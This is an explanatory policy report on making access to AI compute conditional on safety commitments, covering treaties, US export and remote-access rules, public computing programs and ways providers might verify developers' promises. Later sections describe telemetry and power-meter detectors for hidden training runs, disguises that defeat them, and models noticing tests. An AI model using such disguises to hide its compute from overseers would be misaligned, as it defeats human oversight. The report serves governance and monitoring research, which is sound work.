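The draft treaty is the simplest scheme. Each country would enforce the cap at home, report its large clusters, and regularly practice stopping a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model. Member countries would meet every year to review the cap and negotiate over a new international agency that could take over the reviews and check compliance. Until the agency existed, though, enforcement would depend on each government, including any that wanted to break the cap. A government could also leave the treaty with six months' notice.

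Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" made up of eleven controls that would make forbidden runs physically difficult. Some would be in the chips, which might stop after a certain number of operations or need a license to keep working. Others include a worldwide register of chips, customer checks, and limits on how many chips factories may produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, which employers withhold from wages before anyone can dodge it, while auditors look for what they missed. An expert panel would lower the limit on compute as developers learned to build equally capable models with less of it. The plan has no single switch or operator, which makes it harder to abuse and probably slower to use.

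The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join. Governments would track down the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware, anywhere else. Inspectors would make sure that the monitored chips were running existing models and not training large new ones. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could let developers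 get around the cap by using less compute. If a country defied the coalition, its members could impose sanctions or, eventually, disrupt that country's AI project by other means.

The ban in this plan starts at a hundredth of the amount of compute that American developers once only had to report. A developer could not earn more compute by behaving well, as it could in Heim and colleagues' scheme. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so one company's precautions would not be enough. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include a research field with years of success on such problems and agreement that its methods work. People who think current methods are good enough, or that the danger is far off, will see the ban as withholding a useful technology from everyone for no good reason.

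Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. This delay is a serious problem for the pause button. It matters less for Scher and colleagues, who would begin with human inspectors, but their plan requires the two rival powers to let those inspectors in. They admit that the political will does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project has its own international plan, which according to Axios' *First look* (2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040, but the group now thinks domestic rules might come first.

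### Objections and replies

Many objections to these schemes are about evasion, since the most reckless projects have the most reason to move to a country without conditions. Heim and colleagues accept this, and compare countries that might attract AI companies through lax rules to Ireland, which attracted multinationals through low taxes. One of their replies is an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Another is a club formed by the United States and its allies, which control the supply of advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to any country that did not impose similar oversight. The power to withhold compute would then move from providers to the governments that control chip exports. The club might also hurt American chip companies, and it would work only while its chips are the best.

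Nobody seems to know how many developers would move, and Heim and colleagues ask for research on the question. The AI Futures Project says American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. These claims are compatible, because a follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does but can still close the gap.

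A developer could also stay where it is and split a training run among several providers, so that each one sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one, and there are hardly that many. This is a good argument about the next generation of models, but it is weaker for a developer that wants to go only slightly over the threshold, which might need just two or three providers. It also fails if lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged while the leading models grow past it.

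Some developers own their data centers, so they would have to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues would give these developers the same duties as other providers and add whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and perhaps licenses that could be revoked. Those measures might work, but the scheme would lose its main advantage, which is that an independent company is already in a position to check. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when a provider has invested in its customer and profits from its progress. Heim and colleagues worry that the two will collude, and suggest rules to keep them independent. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it has a motive to hinder Anthropic rather than collude with it.

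Privacy is a harder problem. The main reply is that a provider can do most of these checks with data it already has, about a few very large companies, and need only tell the government when it has good reason to suspect a breach. This may not reassure foreign customers. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts under a surveillance law. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer to its own government if that government is an ally. Privacy also limits the conditions a provider can enforce, since the provider cannot tell from billing data whether a developer tested its model properly.

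Finally, the checks could be expensive for businesses. American financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and if AI companies faced similar costs, only the largest could afford them. Egan and Heim expect the cost to be much lower, because the checks would apply to a few rich providers and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars on a single model. That depends on the compute threshold above which the checks apply. As ordinary developers use more compute, a fixed threshold would cover more of them, which is a reason to raise it. There is also a reason to lower it, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. Egan and Heim would have the government and industry review the threshold regularly.

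## Which conditions do governments already attach to compute?

Governments already attach many conditions to compute, but almost none concern how carefully a commercial developer tests or limits its models. American export rules mainly protect national security, so they depend on which country a buyer comes from and whether it can keep chips away from barred users. Public computing programs mainly try to ensure that their compute is used for research. A January 2025 order on leasing federal land came closest to setting a safety condition, but President Trump revoked it six months later.

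### Easier access for secure data centers

Exporters need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell the most advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS can attach terms to a license and suspend or revoke it later. Deliberate violators can face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can bar a company from buying American technology at all. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which covers nearly all the advanced ones.

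In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licensing system in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Under this "AI diffusion rule", 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost none. Most other countries faced a cap on chip imports, which the White House put at about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes this cap as the main mechanism of control.

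A data-center operator could exceed this limit if BIS approved it as a "validated end user", which gave operators a strong commercial reason to seek approval. An approved operator from an allied country could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country subject to the limit. An approved operator from one of the limited countries could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the combined limit for all unapproved buyers in its country.

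In return, the operator had to show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it had a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a credible plan to meet them, according to the bureau's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Approved operators from allied countries also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. BIS could then add conditions or require a license.

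These terms protected the chips, and any model weights stored on them, from theft and diversion. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, also set a condition on conduct: an operator needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. This might have excluded an operator that helped a government spy on dissidents. But the condition applied to the company running the data center, which would still have met it if an AI developer renting the chips had released a model without any safety tests.

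Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and several allied governments had objected to the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and lawyers were unsure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it in November 2026, including its controls on exporting the weights of certain unpublished models. So nobody knows whether operators would have accepted its terms, or how strictly BIS would have judged a "credible plan".

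### Terms for the Gulf and China

After dropping the diffusion rule, the Trump administration negotiated with individual countries and companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not specify.

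An earlier Gulf deal used broader language. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies said they had given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about secure and responsible AI development. These may include something close to a safety commitment, but the companies didn't explain in the announcement what "responsible" would require or whether G42 would lose any compute if it fell short.

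China faces much stricter limits. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company's data center is outside China. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance to correct exporters who apparently thought this requirement had lapsed along with the diffusion rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

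In January 2026 BIS made it easier to get a license for some chips below the top of the range, such as Nvidia's H200. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) show what the government wanted to protect. An exporter has to show that:

- American customers can still get enough of the product, and making chips for China won't use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what customers in the United States receive;
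- the Chinese buyer runs know-your-customer checks, so that barred organizations can't use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory has tested every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The exporter also has to list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The first two terms protect American supply, and the others protect national security. Two of them bear a fairly superficial resemblance to ideas from the safety proposals. The know-your-customer checks screen for barred organizations, not for developers training very powerful models. The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, but nobody has to test the models the buyer trains on them.

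### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

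The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, largely closes this gap. It makes the license for the physical chips depend on who will use them, though it still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will supply "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who will use the chips.

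Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

If a data center in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the seller needs a license before shipping them. If the data center at first rents them only to Japanese companies and takes on the Chinese developer a year later, the operator needs a license then, even though the chips haven't moved. Renting the developer 500 chips in each of two buildings doesn't avoid the requirement if the buildings are networked to work as one, because BIS counts them together. The developer could apparently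 still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it might work quite well for serving users.

The threshold is very low by the standards of the safety proposals. At the efficiency Heim and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s would take about 12 years to reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from renting chips for large-scale training or inference. Its stated concerns are weapons development, cyberattacks, espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that recommend products to online shoppers, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat.

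Data centers that already supplied this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions", which would cut off new chips but let them keep the ones they have. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal. Operators may therefore be at risk for deals they thought were allowed.

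The same rule requires a license to export any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supplies. This resembles the club of chip-controlling countries that Heim and colleagues suggested, except that the United States is acting alone and the condition concerns China, not AI safety.

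BIS will consider license applications case by case, so it could in principle ask how a Chinese developer tests its models. But under the rule, testing them well doesn't guarantee the developer anything. The license requirement applies to Chinese companies and not to American ones, regardless of how careful they are.

### Evidence that withholding compute works

Early evidence suggests that losing rented chips would delay Chinese developers' new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, usually goes about six months between major models. People familiar with the company said it expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish training and release its next flagship model by the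 end of 2026, but one source said the new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

Unnamed people made this forecast about a complete cutoff a week after the rule began. Companies in Moonshot's position might also exaggerate the damage to argue for relief, or play it down to reassure investors. Chips are only part of the problem. Z.AI's model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Still, doubling the time between models would be a serious setback, because a model can fall behind within months.

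Some data center operators in Asia are already responding to the rule by approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to a report in The Business Times. If they succeed, providers will lose less from the rule than Chinese developers will, and will have less reason to help anyone evade it.

Evasion is nevertheless a large problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about one and a half times the power of the largest AI site in the world. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover only about 256 chips,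 far too few to replace a large foreign cluster. Smuggling on the scale estimated in *No Red Flags* could replace much more. Officials have therefore become interested in chips that can report their location.

The Moonshot case suggests that a developer would care a great deal about losing compute. It can't show whether a developer would accept stricter safety practices to keep its supply, because Moonshot can't get its overseas chips back by testing its models better.

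### Public computers for research

The main public computing programs in the United States, Europe and Britain all select users mostly by who they are and what their projects are for.

| Program | Size | Who can use it | What users promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Donated time on government and company machines, shared among several hundred projects | American researchers and teachers, and small companies with certain federal grants | To use the time for the approved project, report on it, and follow the host's rules |
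| CalCompute (California) | Not yet built | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| AI factories (EU) | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; the largest machine has about 24,000 advanced chips | Startups, smaller companies and researchers in participating countries | To use the time for the approved project and report on it |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips | British researchers and smaller companies | To use the time for the approved project and follow the host's rules |

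Users who break the rules of one of the programs already operating can generally lose their account or the rest of their allocation. This is a mild form of revocation, since they have usually paid nothing and have no large service running on the machines. The rules mostly prohibit acts such as sharing passwords, attacking other computers or using the computing time for a different project.

The American pilot, which began in January 2024, came closest to choosing users for the sake of safety. Its first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to test models and to understand how they work. This condition restricts a project's topic but does little to govern its conduct. A university team could win computing time to study how to test models for dangerous abilities without promising to run those tests on a model of its own. When the British government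 announced Isambard-AI, it promised priority access for its AI Safety Institute, the public body that studies risks from advanced models. These programs are useful because they give safety research more compute, but they don't change how commercial developers behave.

The stated aim of the law behind the EU's AI factories is European leadership in "trustworthy" AI. But most of the EU's safety duties are in the AI Act, and they apply wherever a developer trained its model. Developers of the largest models must test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If a developer doesn't, the European Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can do either without controlling the developer's chips. For a company that wants to sell in Europe, a fine or a withdrawal order is probably a stronger threat than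 losing time on a public supercomputer.

CalCompute is still a plan. California's SB 53 set up a group to design this public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, and should recommend how to choose projects and what terms to set for them. The cluster's stated purpose is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", so the group could recommend safety conditions for users. But the law doesn't connect the cluster to its rules on safety plans, so a large developer that ignored its own plan could face a civil penalty without losing any right to use CalCompute.

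Even strict terms would have little effect on leading developers such as OpenAI at present, because these programs are too small for them, though a few thousand well-run chips are very useful to a university. Colossus 1 had about 40 times as many chips as Isambard-AI when Anthropic leased it. An EU startup can apply for a "fast lane" allocation of up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^22 training operations on H100s, which is less than a thousandth of the American reporting threshold.

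The European Commission wants each of the EU's planned gigafactories to hold around 100,000 advanced chips, enough to train a very large model, and to combine public money with private investment. A commercial developer might depend on one, so a safety term in the contract would matter. But the developer could refuse the term and rent from an American provider that asked for less, which would work against the EU's aim of using the gigafactories to help European companies catch up.

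### Federal land

A day after announcing the diffusion rule, the Biden administration offered AI developers land with access to power. Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites for very large AI data centers. Companies would compete for leases, pay the full cost of building, and add enough clean electricity to match what they used. The administration wanted construction to begin by January 2026 and the data centers to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

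The companies would also have had to meet strict security standards. According to the White House's summary, the order required evaluations of how models developed on these sites would affect national security. The evaluations would presumably have covered whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Of these measures, this is the clearest case of a government requiring model evaluations as a condition of access to something a commercial developer needs.

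The condition was still narrow, because an evaluation for national security might miss other harms, such as a model that deceives its users. It also required only that the models be evaluated. A developer whose model did badly would not necessarily have had to change it or give up the site, and the consequences would have depended largely on the leases. The government would not have owned the chips either, so to enforce a lease it might have had to evict a company from a building full of the company's own equipment, which would have been slow and expensive.

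Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before any company had built a data center under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, also offers federal land but concentrates on faster permits. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. On July 24, the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The new order drops the clean-power requirement and doesn't require anyone to evaluate the models companies develop on the land.

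## How could a provider tell whether a developer keeps its commitments?

The 2025 order on federal land would have required developers to evaluate their models, but someone would still have had to check that they did. A compute provider that puts safety terms in a contract has the same problem, because it runs the machines the developer uses but does not normally see what is on them. How much it can check depends largely on what the developer has promised.

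### Promises that could go into a contract

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares twelve of these policies. All twelve companies promise safeguards on released models, and eleven promise to protect model weights from theft. Nine would hold back a release if the safeguards weren't ready, and eight would halt development. A provider could copy any of these promises into a contract. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out compute, have such policies for their own models.

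Many of the promises are if-then commitments. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky defines these as commitments to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model must release it only in a way that reliably stops determined users from getting that help, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

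A commitment with a trigger and a duty suits a contract, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached the trigger. If the trigger is the ability to help novices build a biological weapon, the ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build one, which nobody can responsibly do. Testers instead use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, but a model that does badly on them may do better with a different prompt or more tools. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the duty applies.

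Developers also revise their policies. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, though it did not lower its existing protections. It has amended the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. If a contract had required Anthropic to follow "its published policy", the promise to pause would have dropped out in February without the provider's agreement. Naming the old version in the contract would have prevented this, but it would also have held Anthropic to a promise that it had come to think was a mistake.

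Other parts of the newer policy would be easier to use in a contract. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. A provider can check the date, but Anthropic itself judged that the method was good enough.

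Most commitments have some parts that a provider can check and others that it can't:

| Commitment | What a provider can observe | What an outside auditor could check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Chips, hours and probably whether the job is training | Which model came out of the run | That the developer has disclosed all its other suppliers |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Whether the developer published results | Whether the tests took place, and how thorough they were | That the tests would reveal every dangerous ability |
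| Protect the weights | The security of the provider's own buildings and network | The developer's access rules and defenses | That nobody has already copied the weights unnoticed |
| Put safeguards on released models | Whether the safeguards resist attacks that any customer could try | Internal test results and records of misuse | That they will resist new kinds of attack |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Whether the model is on sale | Whether staff are already using it | That the company will keep holding it back under commercial pressure |

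*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anyone can see whether a new Claude model goes on sale, but a provider would need access to the company to find out whether employees are using an unreleased one.

Musk's condition that a company take "the right steps" to make its AI good for humanity doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because no record of chips, tests or documents would settle whether a developer had met it. A friendly provider and a hostile one should reach the same answer about whether a checkable condition has been met. But checkable conditions tend to be narrow, so a developer could publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

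### What the provider sees

Providers collect a lot of information just to run their business. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and sorted the data by how easily a customer could falsify it. Names, addresses and payment details are fairly easy to fake. Billing records, which show how many machines a customer used and for how long, are almost impossible for the customer to alter.

Providers measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment working properly. Some also take readings inside each machine, such as how busy the chips are and how fast data moves through their memory. A customer can distort these readings by changing how its software runs, but this will probably slow its work.

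Providers' terms of service generally let them look at a customer's code, training data or model only with the customer's permission, for essential maintenance, or when the law requires it.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running, such as training or inference, from signs like chip use and network traffic. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and send little to the outside world. An inference service, which answers users' requests, has constant traffic with the internet, and its load rises and falls with demand.

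Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well chip readings reveal training that a customer is trying to hide. They recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a run was training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and improved the program in response.

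The detector averaged about 95% accuracy against most disguises it had not seen before. On the hardest ones, its accuracy ranged from 43%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 87%. Training is difficult to hide completely because of the extra work the chips must do. After a model processes an example, they must work backward through the network to calculate how to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations as processing the example did.

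False alarms may matter more to a provider than missed cases. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training. That rate is tolerable if the provider only asks the customer for an explanation, but far too high if it reports the customer to a regulator or cuts off the chips. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about a cluster the size of Colossus.

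These readings come from the chips themselves. That works when a provider is checking a tenant, because the provider controls the machines, but a developer that owns its data center could feed false readings to an inspector. Researchers have therefore tried measuring electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also relies on measurements from an H200.

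Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole building, because a sensor on every chip would be impractical in a large data center. In each step of a training run, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference produces no such regular pattern. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

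An operator could hide the beat by making the amount of work in each step vary wildly. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated the building's power use rather than measuring it in a real building, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

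### Counting the operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's job has used. The simplest method is to do the same sum from billing records that a provider would do before accepting a large order. For the 220,000 chips that Anthropic first leased at Colossus 1, this gives:

220,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations a day

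At that rate, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, in about 13 days.

The calculation assumes that every chip is roughly as fast as an H100, that the chips average 40% of their top speed, and that all of them work on one job without interruption. At the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume, the run would take 15 or 16 days. With half the chips, still at 40%, it would take 26 days. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A contract that sets a threshold should therefore state how to count operations. A provider can narrow the estimate by measuring how busy the chips were.

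Even the rough version is useful because it gives an upper limit. A customer that rents 5,000 such chips for a month can do only about 5 × 10^24 operations at the same efficiency, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its own machines without investigating further. But the limit doesn't cover chips the customer rents elsewhere.

The count also doesn't show what the operations were for. If Anthropic used all of Colossus 1 to answer users' requests, the cluster would still pass 10^26 operations every two weeks. A provider needs workload classification as well to tell one large training run from a popular chatbot.

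Neither method shows whether the developer tested its model for safety. If the tests took 10^22 operations, the full cluster could finish them in under two minutes. They would also look like ordinary inference, because they mostly consist of a model answering questions. Misuse is just as hard to detect, because a request for help writing a computer virus uses the chips in much the same way as a request for help with homework.

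### Proving that a test took place

Confidential computing might let a developer prove such facts without showing the provider its model. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run a job in a protected area that the provider can't read. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip ran that software.

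The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how this could work for a safety test. The developer and an evaluator agree on a testing program that both can inspect. The developer supplies its encrypted model, and the evaluator supplies secret questions. The chip runs the test and releases only a signed score, so the developer can't prepare for the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. A provider could make that score a condition of further compute.

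In 2026 the chips existed, but companies had not yet built most of the service around them. Ansari found that in May none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon gave customers this kind of proof with a model's answers. He estimated that companies could add it in two or three years, and attributed the delay to their product decisions, not missing technology. Some developers publish their own descriptions of their safety test results, but without a signature that an outsider could check. Methods for proving facts about training, such as which data a developer used, are less advanced.

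A signed test result would show only that one file passed one test, so the developer would have to prove separately that it serves the same file to the public. Proving that it had not secretly trained another model would be harder still, because the developer would need to account for all the work its chips did. Ansari describes a proposed chip design that could support such proofs, but the design is at an early stage. The UN board warns that the protection would probably not hold against every national government.

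### Watching a model in use

All these methods work better for training than for inference. A large training run is a single job that lasts for weeks and belongs to one customer. Inference consists of a huge number of short requests, often from people the provider has never dealt with. As Ansari points out, the company that trains a model, the company that offers it to the public and the person who uses it may all be different parties. The provider's customer could be honest while somebody further down the chain is planning an attack.

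A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains". Users can let a model reason for longer, connect it to other software, or give it data that the developer never had. In one example, a small open model performed as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, when it was given more compute per question. In another, Google DeepMind connected a model to tools for reading and debugging code, and the combined system found a previously unknown security flaw. A safety test that the provider has verified may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do with the same model months later.

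A provider could look for unusual bursts of inference, since searching software for security flaws may take a lot of it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such bursts would stand out, and they would be especially hard to see at a site like Colossus, where the provider sees only the total load from all of Anthropic's users. A single user who kept 1,000 chips busy would account for less than half a percent of the load.

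The developer is in a much better position than the provider to look for misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all measure each request and link it to an account, according to Ansari. So a more practical condition might require the developer to watch for misuse and report serious cases. The records may not last long, though. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and lets some approved customers choose to have none of their content kept.

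In his earlier paper on hardware, Ansari warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as they converge. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is inference. The detectors from 2026 may therefore need regular retraining, and a contract that treats training and inference differently may become harder to enforce.

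### The privacy objection

A developer might reasonably object to any of this monitoring. Even without reading code, a provider could probably tell when a customer began a large training run and roughly how big it was, which is valuable information for a competitor such as SpaceX. Monitoring inference also raises privacy concerns, because the requests contain people's medical questions, legal problems and private conversations.

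The usual reply to privacy concerns is that a provider can rely on data it already has. This reply is strong for readings taken once a second but weaker for more detailed ones. Rahman and Tajdari call their own method privacy-preserving, but they cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A contract could limit how often the provider takes readings, how long it keeps them and which employees can see them.

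Goemans and colleagues suggest that software could scan the content of requests for a few kinds of serious misuse, such as developing pathogens, and record only those it flagged with high confidence. A person might look at the record only if the account also showed an unusual burst of computing and had no known legitimate reason for it. That would expose far fewer conversations than general monitoring, but the software would still have to scan every conversation. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or commercially viable, particularly for customers that run their own models on rented chips.

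### Auditors inside the company

The parties could instead leave the checking to an outside auditor, who would see the developer's secrets and tell the provider only the conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of future AI law.

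Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on how closely the company watches the model. Models may also notice they are being tested. Apollo has a stake in the argument, since it does external testing itself, but an auditor who sees only the final model can't check most of what happened earlier.

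The first results show that what a provider can learn from an outside assessment depends heavily on the terms of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. That might be enough for a provider that trusts METR, because a provider needs a reliable conclusion more than it needs the evidence.

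Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the team is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, but this doesn't rule out friendships. Access also varies between companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

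A compute contract could answer part of Gyges's objection by tying sanctions to an auditor's findings. The contract would name the auditor and the promises to check. For each promise, the auditor would report that the developer had kept it, had broken it, or had not allowed enough access to tell. If a promise had been broken, the contract would set the response, which could range from a deadline for fixing the problem to a loss of chips. The contract would also need a penalty for refusing access, because otherwise a developer that expected a bad finding could shut the auditor out. Anthropic could still dismiss METR, but doing so would breach its agreement with a major supplier.

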